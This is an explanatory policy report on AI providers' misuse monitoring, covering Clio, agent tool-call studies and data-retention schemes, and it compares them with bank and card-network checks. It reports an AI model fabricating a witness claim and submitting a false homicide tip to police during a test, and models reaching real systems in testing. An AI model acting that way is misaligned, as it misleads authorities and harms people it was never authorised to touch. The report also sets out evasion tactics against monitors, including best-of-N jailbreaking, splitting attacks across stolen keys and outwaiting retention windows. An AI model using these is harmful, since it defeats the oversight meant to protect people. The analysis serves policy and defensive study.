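Clio can also show where classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers had often flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. The CVs were probably flagged because they are full of personal information. A provider that looked at flags one at a time might have been slow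 to notice these patterns. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

### What the groups can support

A group in Clio is a good reason to investigate something, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how common that thing is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), written as guidance for the outside researchers, strongly recommends against using the groups to measure how often a harm occurs.

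One reason is that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if a researcher asks what went wrong in each one and provides no way to answer "nothing". Its descriptions can also exaggerate, calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The instructions for writing descriptions encourage this because Anthropic would rather Clio flag too many concerns than miss a real one.

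The sizes of the groups aren't reliable measurements either. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, and one topic may be split among several. Each conversation goes into a single group, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations in the Claude app cover more than one topic. The published accuracy figures are for questions about topics, so they don't apply to findings about how Claude behaved or how users felt. Mistakes are also hard to spot because the researchers cannot read the conversations.

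If Clio produced a group called "toys giving children unsafe advice", Anthropic should read some of the conversations and contact the toy makers, as long as its rules let staff do so. It shouldn't use the group to announce that, say, 2% of toys give unsafe advice. A better way to estimate that rate would be to sort every conversation into fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", and have people check a sample.

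Clio also cannot find a single serious case, because it works by grouping many similar conversations. Something may be happening even if no group shows it. If one toy told one child to hide from her parents, Clio would probably put the conversation in a large group about games, where it would go unnoticed.

### Why Anthropic cannot follow a customer's agent

Grouping can show what kinds of things people do with a model, but to understand an agent, a provider needs to know what it did from start to finish. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines agents on Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent for programmers.

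For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see how long the agent worked before it stopped. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th-percentile stretch grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic could also see that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

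Anthropic could do none of this for customers' agents because, it says, it has "no reliable way to associate independent requests to our API" into sessions. It can link requests from Claude Code, which it builds, but customers design their own agents and Anthropic mostly doesn't know how they work. It therefore examined 998,481 tool calls separately, each a single instruction from Claude to use a tool.

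Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent seemed to be working, using the rest of the request as context. But that context couldn't show what the agent did next or what other agents were doing on the same job.

Suppose a debt collector's AI agent looks up where a woman works, drafts a polite letter and emails it to her employer. Someone who sees only that email has little reason to worry. If the agent sends the employer another polite letter every hour for three days, it is harassing her, but any single tool call may not reveal the harassment.

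The API study's results were fairly reassuring. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the actions. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved somehow. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. However, Claude inferred all of these figures from context, and when people checked its classifications, they found it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It could also miss people who reviewed the output later, inside the customer's own systems.

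Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real. Agents ordered cryptocurrency trades, but the company couldn't see whether anybody carried them out. In one of the riskiest groups, agents hid code that would steal API keys, and Anthropic believes many of these cases were security tests.

The sample also over-represented long jobs, because a programming agent that edits 500 files had 500 chances to appear in it, while a clinic's agent that checks one drug dose had one. Anthropic again left out groups with too few customers, so an unusual and dangerous product could have been missing from the results.

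A code for each session would close part of this gap, if developers agreed to attach one to every request. It would also give the provider a step-by-step record of how a customer's product works, which some developers would not want to share. Anthropic calls for the industry to develop privacy-preserving ways to link requests but does not propose a particular one.

### Activity divided among providers

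Session codes would still cover only the requests that one provider receives. DeepSeek seems to have collected answers from at least two providers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted may have been a small part of what DeepSeek collected, but Anthropic could not tell that from its own records.

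Anthropic now shares technical indicators of copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. This makes it easier to detect a campaign split across providers, but it can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly links an honest firm to a copying network and shares the firm's details, the firm could lose access to several models at around the same time. Each provider might then refer the firm to another for an explanation.

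Providers could also warn one another about toy makers they had banned, but they would first have to agree on what deserves a warning. Google forbids children's products that Anthropic allows, so Google might have banned a company only for making a toy.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Even complete records don't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem quickly. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up tasks and carried them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page with a form for witnesses.

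Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited sending forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its own account two days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. They called the delay "unacceptable".

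Almost none of the obstacles in this section applied in this case. The model, the test and the logs were all Anthropic's, and it had no customer's privacy to protect. But the tip was short and polite, and its wording contained little that a classifier would flag. A checker could recognise it as false only by knowing that the witness was a language model and that the form was real.

The 72 days are not an estimate of how long a customer's violation would go unnoticed, because Anthropic may well watch customers' traffic more closely than its own tests, and a victim or a journalist may report a customer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal, but the company still switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably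 catch such behaviour.

Searching old records is much easier once somebody knows what to look for. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached real systems during testing, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found similar cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later searched far more widely, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* counts four incidents in total. Anthropic could search only because it had kept the transcripts, and some of its API customers have arranged for it to keep none of theirs.

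## How long to keep customers' data and who may read it

A customer that asks a provider to keep none of its data usually has a good reason. A hospital's software may send a patient's notes to a model, and a law firm's may send a client's account of a crime. Neither organisation wants another company to have a copy. But a provider that has deleted the text can't review it when somebody complains or compare it with text that arrives later.

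### Five arrangements

By default, OpenAI logs nearly everything developers send through its API to detect misuse. These abuse monitoring logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

The 30-day limit applies only to these logs. Some features store text because they need it to work. If a developer has OpenAI save a conversation so that its product can continue it later, OpenAI keeps the conversation until the developer deletes it. A developer that assumes everything is deleted after 30 days may have years of old conversations on OpenAI's servers.

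OpenAI lets approved customers choose one of two stricter settings. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, it leaves their prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, but they can still use every feature, including those that store text. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI also switches off optional storage in its main APIs. Even under ZDR, OpenAI may keep an encrypted intermediate form of a long prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it, to avoid processing the same prompt twice. Batch jobs and some other features also store text if a ZDR customer uses them.

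Classifiers still check each exchange under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI promises to leave "customer content" out of the logs, but this appears to let it record that a classifier flagged an exchange. It could then notice that 12 of a customer's exchanges were flagged in a week, though it couldn't reread them or search the thousands that weren't flagged.

Two newer arrangements keep the text but limit who can read it. In one, the provider stores encrypted logs that its software can check but its staff normally can't open. In the other, the customer stores the logs and lets the provider's software check them there.

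| Arrangement | Who holds the content | Who can read it | Can software find patterns over time? | Who acts on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day abuse monitoring logs | The provider | The provider's software, and authorised reviewers | Yes, until the provider deletes the logs | The provider |
| OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI, but only for features that store text | OpenAI's software, as it processes each request | Only in flags and account data | OpenAI, usually without the text |
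| Zero data retention | The customer, if it keeps its own records | The provider's software, as it processes each request | Only in flags and account data | The provider, without the text |
| Provider-held encrypted logs closed to staff | The provider | The provider's software; staff only if the law requires it | Yes | The provider, from a limited signal |
| Customer-held logs checked by the provider's software | The customer | The customer's staff and the provider's software | Yes, within that customer's logs | The customer; OpenAI can also act on a limited signal |

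OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a customer for a particular model if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. Staff may then read the customer's exchanges with that model if a classifier flags them. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing before making this change. The notice is fair to honest customers, but it also gives anyone misusing the model a chance to stop before staff can read their exchanges.

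### The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images

If OpenAI's scan of an uploaded image detects possible child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, whatever privacy setting the customer uses, even zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

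There are strong grounds for this exception, but customers should explain to their own users that it limits "zero" retention. If a father sends a medical app a photograph of his daughter's rash and the classifier mistakes it for abuse, a stranger may look at the picture, even though the app's maker had arranged for OpenAI to keep nothing. The exception covers only images, so OpenAI does not keep a ZDR customer's text, even if it is a message about abusing a child.

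### The 2026 dispute over stored prompts

Anthropic also offered ZDR to business customers, but not for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days for all "Mythos-class" models, on every platform that sold them. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the stored text stayed with the cloud company. Customers could keep ZDR for older models, but those using Anthropic's own platform had to set up a separate workspace for the new ones.

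In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the passage.

A week later, OpenAI announced that it would not follow. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for misuse across a customer's related exchanges while OpenAI's staff see none of the text. The customer could store the text or have OpenAI store it under encryption keys that the customer controls. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The early testers included Microsoft and Databricks.

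On 1 September, 12 weeks after its rule took effect, Anthropic announced a similar system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own keys, while Anthropic's software searches them for serious misuse. Until the system was ready, Anthropic would let eligible customers use ZDR with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

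Customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack reported, but they can now choose where to store it. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone who doesn't join the new scheme or qualify for the interim one. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change.

Both systems have since moved beyond a preview. OpenAI published its technical white paper, *Private Safety Processing Overview*, on 22 September, and its documentation now lists the system as an option for ZDR customers who set up their own storage and meet further requirements. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Customers can use it on Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud,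 with Microsoft Foundry to follow.

Anthropic now extends the interim ZDR offer to Fable 5.2, but only for a customer's internal applications. A bank could use the offer for a tool that helps its analysts, but Bramble's maker couldn't use it for a bear it sells to families. Anthropic has agreed separate terms that let some companies building products on Claude offer ZDR to their own business customers.

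### Why Anthropic wants stored prompts

Anthropic's best argument is that some attacks look harmless, or at least unsuccessful, when each request is viewed alone. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others, 500 of them would give the attacker about a 92% chance of at least one success. A provider that deletes each request as it arrives may not recognize that the 500 odd requests belong to one attack.

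OpenAI accepts this part of the argument. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access and what security tools can detect. Either conversation alone could come from a student, but together they might be preparation for a break-in.

Stolen API keys are perhaps an even better example, because the customer is the victim. A thief who uses a bank's key may send requests that would be normal from a software company. To notice the theft, a provider has to know what the bank usually sends. Pogorelec describes a case from Anthropic's threat intelligence report in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation targeted about 50 organisations.

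These arguments justify storing the text for software to check. Letting staff read some of it requires a further argument, which is that software makes many mistakes. In the earlier worked example, fewer than half of the alarms were true even after two rounds of automated checks, and a human reviewer who could read the conversation would clear many of the false ones. Anthropic still thinks a human reviewer adds value, but now accepts that the reviewer can work for the customer.

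The argument for 30 days in particular is much weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic says it must store data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that 30 days is the right period. An attacker who knows the limit can wait 31 days between steps. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed in its test logs for 72 days. If a customer's agent had sent the tip and no classifier had flagged it, a 30-day log would have been deleted six weeks before anyone looked.

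Keeping everything for a year would catch more of these cases but would also put more people's words at risk. A customer that sends 10,000 requests a day has about 300,000 stored at any time under a 30-day rule, and 3.65 million under a one-year rule. Anthropic could publish how many of its investigations relied on text more than a week old, or more than three weeks. That would show customers what they gain from the extra days without revealing anybody's prompts.

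### Why regulated customers object

Many of the customers who objected to Anthropic's rule supported monitoring. Banks already watch their own staff for misconduct, and the firms Anthropic consulted wanted help doing the same for AI agents. But they objected to having Anthropic's staff read the data. Rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, market-sensitive information or drug safety reports, and these firms have already trained and cleared their own people to handle such material.

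A firm may also have promised to tell its clients which outside companies hold their data. If Anthropic becomes one of those companies, the firm could have to notify every client and change contracts. The Next Web adds that storage by the provider is hard to approve under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, and under special rules for health and financial records.

These firms have to send Anthropic the text of a contract for its model to summarise it, but a copy that exists for a few seconds is much less risky than one that exists for a month. A thief can take only what is stored at the time of the break-in, and a reviewer can't read a conversation that the company has already deleted.

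The people with the most at stake usually have no say in how their data is handled. A patient doesn't choose the hospital's model provider and probably doesn't know it has one. She may have agreed to let the hospital's staff see her notes, but that hardly amounts to agreeing to let a safety reviewer at a software company read them.

Customers can protect some of this information by removing it before it leaves their systems. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) compares eight techniques for this on 1,300 prompts with 4,014 labelled sensitive passages. Replacing names and account numbers may be enough to protect an invoice, but it would do much less to protect a novelist's manuscript or a psychiatrist's notes, because the story itself is sensitive.

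### How software can check a log that staff can't read

Encryption alone doesn't stop a provider's employees from reading customers' text, because the provider's software has to decrypt the text to check it and could then pass it to them. The provider can promise in a contract that this won't happen, and the customer can record each time the software opens the logs. But the customer still has to trust the provider about what the software does after that.

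Confidential computing offers stronger evidence. The provider runs its software on hardware that prevents even the machine's owner from reading the software's memory. The hardware can also send the customer a signed statement of exactly which program is running, so the customer can confirm that it is the one an auditor examined. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on confidential computing for their models.

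Even a program that works as described has to report something to be useful. OpenAI learns each alert's category and severity. Shiina and colleagues describe the signals in Private Safety Processing as predefined and limited for each review, but they consider it an open problem how much the signals from many reviews could reveal together.

A signal that names one of eight categories and one of four severities has 32 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, far too little to reproduce a sentence. But 1,000 reviews of the same conversation, each designed to extract something different, could in theory reveal 5,000 bits, enough for about 600 characters of ordinary text. A provider would have to misuse its own system deliberately to do this, and limiting the number of reviews would make it harder.

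Shiina and colleagues built a system called CORDE, which requires software to record exactly what information about a user it is sending, to whom and why, before that information leaves the protected hardware. The record goes in a log that the user can inspect and nobody can secretly alter. This makes a bad disclosure very difficult to hide, though it doesn't prevent one. On 723 test tasks for an AI agent, the extra recording made the work take only 0.44% longer.

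In a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the other practical difficulties that remain. An update changes the program the customer has checked, so somebody has to check it again, possibly in a hurry if the update fixes a security hole.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

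Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's software describes a suspicious pattern in a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates. This works well if an employee is misusing the model or a thief has stolen a key, but badly if the company itself is responsible. For example, if a security firm used Claude to break into the systems of a client's competitors, the software might correctly detect the attack and then send the warning to the people carrying it out.

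OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can see that the firm keeps triggering severe cyber alerts and can suspend the account, but it would have to do so without reading any of the firm's exchanges. The firm might reply that its client had authorised every test. OpenAI could then ask for the relevant exchanges and treat a refusal as grounds for suspension, but an innocent law firm might have to refuse because the exchanges are confidential.

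Anthropic's announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there", and doesn't mention an equivalent signal to Anthropic. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check individual exchanges, so a dishonest customer couldn't simply ask for ransomware, and Anthropic can still see the customer's account details and how much it uses the service. But Anthropic stored prompts mainly to find patterns that those classifiers miss. If only the customer receives the flags, the scheme loses much of that benefit when the customer is dishonest. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards, so Anthropic is even less directly involved.

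In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said of the original dispute that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. Anthropic's new scheme seems to let the customer keep both. Anthropic could close much of the gap by receiving each alert's category and severity, as OpenAI does, which would reveal little about an honest bank.

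How much this matters depends on who can use the scheme. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 organisations, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Such a bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers, and its security team wants to know about a stolen key. A six-week-old company that had supplied an email address and a payment card would not warrant the same trust.

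Careless customers are probably a more common problem than criminal ones. Help Net Security notes that customers now have to provide the staff to read the alerts. A firm that receives 20 false alarms in a row may stop reading its alerts. The provider could require a response to each severe alert within, say, five working days, and ask the firm to state only whether it found misuse and what it did about it.

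A customer that holds the logs could also delete the worst parts. The provider could detect this without keeping any text. It already counts requests for billing, so it would notice if a customer had paid for 10,000 requests and stored only 9,200. It could also keep a hash of each exchange, which is a short code calculated from the text. If anybody changed a word, the code would no longer match.

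The monitoring is also narrow. Anthropic says it looks for serious misuse, including work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. A debt collection company whose AI agent harasses people at their workplaces might never trigger an alert, wherever the company keeps its logs.

### Comparing logs that different customers hold

A large bank may have hundreds of accounts, and software that searches the bank's logs can compare those accounts with one another. Comparing the bank's logs with a hospital's is much harder, because each organisation holds its own logs, encrypted with its own keys. Neither company's announcement explains how its software would compare logs across organisations.

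Suppose a thief has stolen API keys from a bank, a hospital and a retailer. The thief uses the bank's account to look for weak servers, the hospital's to write an exploit and the retailer's to draft a ransom note. Each organisation's logs show only one part of the attack, so a reviewer at the bank may see nothing worse than a routine scan.

The provider would still have some evidence of its own. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account information, usage statistics and billing records. If the three keys suddenly came into use from the same network address at the same hour, a provider that recorded addresses and times could notice without reading any prompts. Such details helped Anthropic trace the accounts that copied Claude. But Anthropic also noticed that the accounts' prompts were nearly identical, which it couldn't have done if each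 customer had held its own text.

Software could compare suspicious prompts from different customers without revealing them in full. It could hash each prompt in the customer's own storage and send only the hashes to the provider, which would look for matches. An attacker could avoid a match by changing one word. Sending embeddings instead would make evasion harder, because prompts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, but embeddings reveal more about what the prompts said.

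Most attackers probably don't need to go to this trouble, because anyone with a payment card can open an ordinary account. The provider still keeps logs of those accounts and can compare them freely. As providers get better at searching those logs, a key stolen from an organisation with private storage becomes more valuable to attackers.

### Courts, staff and intruders

A provider can also lose control of how long it keeps data. In 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. For more than four months, OpenAI suspended its usual 30-day deletion for ordinary API customers. It said at the time that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that any company that can read users' prompts and link them to identities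 will eventually face legal pressure to keep the prompts.

If customers keep the logs themselves, a court can still order them to hand the logs over. But a customer such as a bank would know about the order and could argue for its clients' privacy, while a provider might know nothing about those clients. Encrypted logs held by the provider are less protected from court orders than their name suggests. OpenAI excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law", so it presumably has some way to open them.

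Staff access is easier to limit. Anthropic's employees can't read retained business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. This should discourage them from reading out of curiosity, although they may still remember details such as a patient's name. OpenAI may also use outside contractors. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* says that a review platform receives only flagged content and keeps samples only during the review.

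An intruder could bypass these procedures by getting into a provider's business systems through another firm's software and copying customers' names, contact details and billing records. If the provider keeps prompts in a separate system, the intruder won't get any conversations this way. But an intruder who is looking for prompts and has more time may well get into that system too.

If customers kept their own logs, a thief would have to break into each customer's storage separately, but some customers will guard their storage less well than Anthropic does.

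Zero data retention would not protect the names and contact details in this example. A provider can run a model without storing prompts, but it has to keep a customer's name and address to send bills or warnings.

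## How banks and card networks check their customers

Banks also hold names and addresses for billing, but US law makes them learn much more about their customers. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to help the authorities trace criminal money, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has overall authority to enforce it. Card companies run other checks, mostly by contract, on the businesses that accept cards. These checks are the closer parallel to those of AI model providers, because both kinds of company have to judge a business by how it treats people they never meet.

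### Opening a bank account

Suppose Bramble's maker wants an account at a US bank. *Subpart B—Programs*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires the bank to collect the company's name, business address and tax number before opening the account. The bank must then verify the company's identity within a reasonable time, for instance from its articles of incorporation, and check the company against government lists of suspected terrorists. It must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

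The bank also has to identify the company's beneficial owners, whom FinCEN (2026) defines as everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or through other firms, plus one person who runs it, such as the chief executive. Suppose Ada owns 10% of the toy maker herself and half of a holding company that owns another 40%. She owns 30% in total, so the bank needs her name, date of birth, address and identification number, even though the toy maker's share register lists her as owning only 10%.

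The bank must verify that Ada exists, and a photocopy of her driving licence is enough. But it can accept what the company says about who owns what, unless it knows something that casts doubt on it, so a dishonest company could leave Ada out. The bank can't rely on a government register to catch the omission, because in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

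Since February 2026, FinCEN has also let banks identify a company's owners only once, when the company opens its first account, rather than for each new account. A bank must ask again if it learns something that casts doubt on the earlier answer, or if its own risk procedures require it. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reports that a proposal of 17 November would make this change permanent. The proposal would also stop banks from relying on the tax numbers that the US issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, which would presumably make it harder for some immigrants to open accounts for their firms.

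Finally, the bank has to understand what the account is for, and FinCEN expects it to use the answer as a baseline for judging later activity. If the toy maker said it would sell bears through a few American shops and then receives cash every day from 30 cities, the bank has reason to ask why. A bank doesn't have to collect a forecast of activity from every customer or ask again on a fixed schedule. But it can't ignore the account's purpose, as four of the five AI companies did when PIRG's imaginary toy maker signed up.

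### Suspicious activity reports

Most banks use software to flag unusual payments, which staff then review. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to tell the government about a transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that somebody is trying to evade the rules, or that the payment makes no sense for that customer. The bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it needs the extra time to identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on, it must also telephone the police immediately.

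A bank keeps each report and its evidence for five years, about 60 times as long as OpenAI normally keeps its abuse monitoring logs.

A bank can't tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, since a suspect who knew could move the money or threaten the person who reported it. Many banks took this to mean that they should say very little about anything. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC, September 2026) clarified that a bank may discuss the payments themselves, ask what they were for, and tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists. Banks still don't have to explain a closure, though Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account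 closure* that regulators should make them.

The law also protects a bank and its staff from liability for making a report. If a bank reports an honest toy maker by mistake, the toy maker can't normally win damages. This removes a good reason for staying silent, but it also encourages over-reporting, because a compliance officer who is unsure about a payment is safer filing a report than not. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, and in August 2026 it fined a UBS brokerage $125 million.

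Regulators have proposed relaxing some of this pressure. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that a bank with a properly established programme should face certain kinds of enforcement only for the most serious failures in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule for the banks it supervises in July.

### What banks can tell one another

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share their suspicions with one another. Joining is voluntary, and members are protected from liability, according to the OCC's *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026). In June 2026 the Treasury Department announced updated guidance stating that Section 314(b) covers suspected fraud as well as money laundering. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, welcomed the guidance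 but wants Congress to put the protection into law.

Legal protection hasn't made sharing routine. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts over 7,200 registered institutions, but only about 1,690 mentioned 314(b) in a suspicious activity report. About 65,000 reports mentioned it, 1.4% of the total. Actual use may be higher, because a bank that shares information and finds an innocent explanation may have nothing to report.

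The authorities can also ask financial institutions whether they have accounts for particular people or organisations. In the 2025 fiscal year they did this for 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive responses. AI providers have no such system, so after OpenAI said that Alilo, the maker of the talking rabbit, was not its customer, nobody could send one request to every provider and cloud company asking whether it supplied Alilo.

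### Approving a merchant

When a parent buys a bear online, the parent's bank pays and another bank, called the acquirer, collects the money for the toy maker. Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks and sets the rules. The toy maker cannot take card payments until an acquirer, or a company working under one, has accepted it as a merchant. The acquirer normally looks at the toy maker's registration, owners, finances, website, refund terms and products.

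The acquirer is careful because its own money is at stake. Suppose the toy maker takes $200,000 in Christmas orders and goes bankrupt before shipping any bears. Parents can reclaim their money through their banks, and the acquirer has to cover whatever the toy maker can't repay. The acquirer may therefore hold back part of a risky merchant's takings as a reserve. A model provider loses very little if a bear frightens a child, unless somebody sues or the story reaches the newspapers. That difference in incentives probably explains more about the sign-up forms than any difference in what each kind of company can check.

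The acquirer also gives each merchant a four-digit category code. Toy, hobby and game shops share 5945, and betting businesses use 7995. The code affects fees, and some categories have extra rules. Since October 2021, for example, Mastercard has required acquirers to make sure that adult websites verify the age and identity of everyone shown in their material and review it before publication. Most of the people this protects have no contract with Mastercard. Mastercard makes the acquirer responsible for the website's checks and doesn't have to watch the videos itself.

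Some merchants lie about their categories, much as a toy maker might remove the word "child" from a system prompt. An illegal casino can run its payments through the account of a fake florist. Acquirers look for this by scanning merchants' websites and making test purchases, which give them evidence that isn't in the payment records.

After approving a merchant, the acquirer monitors its disputes. A cardholder who never received a purchase, or received something quite different from the description, can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment. The networks compare each merchant's disputes with its sales and can penalise the acquirer if there are too many. Some cardholders make false claims to get free goods, so disputes are an imperfect measure of merchant misconduct. But through disputes, customers' complaints reach a company that can act on them, and the merchant can't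 easily hide them.

A parent appalled by what Bramble said might well get the money back this way. The complaint would reach the toy maker's acquirer with a code for the reason, but the company that ran the model would not be told about it.

### Payment facilitators and small merchants

Full approval would take too long for someone selling candles at a weekend market. Companies such as Square and Stripe solve this by acting as payment facilitators. A facilitator has a contract with an acquirer and signs up small merchants itself, often within minutes. It has to check them, monitor them and cover their refunds if they disappear. The acquirer is responsible to the card network for the facilitator. Once a small merchant's card sales pass a set annual limit, the merchant normally also needs its own contract with the acquirer.

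Each payment made through a facilitator includes the merchant's name or an identifier, so a card statement might show "SQ *" followed by the name of a café. A model provider often learns less than that about a developer who uses its model through a gateway.

### The list of expelled merchants

Mastercard runs a list called MATCH, which acquirers must check before they accept a merchant. An acquirer must add any merchant it drops for certain reasons, including fraud and disputes that exceed 1% of a month's sales and total at least $5,000. Entries last five years and name the owners as well as the company, so owners can't avoid the list just by registering a new company. OpenAI had no similar list when it banned FoloToy. If FoloToy's owners had applied to another provider the next day, that provider would have had to learn of the ban from the news.

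The list can be hard on small firms. A shop with 900 sales and ten disputes of $600 each in a bad month exceeds both limits, and if its acquirer drops the shop for that reason, the acquirer has to list it. Mastercard doesn't investigate whether the entry is fair, and usually only the acquirer that made the entry can remove it. Other acquirers are allowed to accept the shop, but many won't.

### How well the bank reports work

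Financial institutions and other filers sent FinCEN 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year. Banks and credit unions filed about 2.2 million of those.

The best-known figures on false alarms date back to 2017. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute surveyed 19 financial institutions, which had reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed about 640,000 reports, so around 96% of alerts led to no report. Among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up question from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up question.

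The institute represents banks that want lighter rules. Follow-up questions are also a poor measure of a report's usefulness, because investigators can read it without contacting the bank. Investigators and other authorised users searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. Of the criminal investigations that the US tax agency opened that year, 11.7% began with a report, usually a suspicious activity report. In 88.6% of the cases it opened, the main subject had at least one report on file, but that figure includes routine reports of large cash transactions, which businesses file whether or not they suspect anything, and a report can be on file without having helped.

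FinCEN also publishes FBI figures showing that about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, equal to 0.4% of those filed that year, included people under investigation in five of the bureau's programmes. The other 99.6% may still have been useful, since 464 agencies can search the data. In a survey, 91% of those who use the data found it valuable, though FinCEN warns that few people responded. Users also can't say much about reports that nobody opens.

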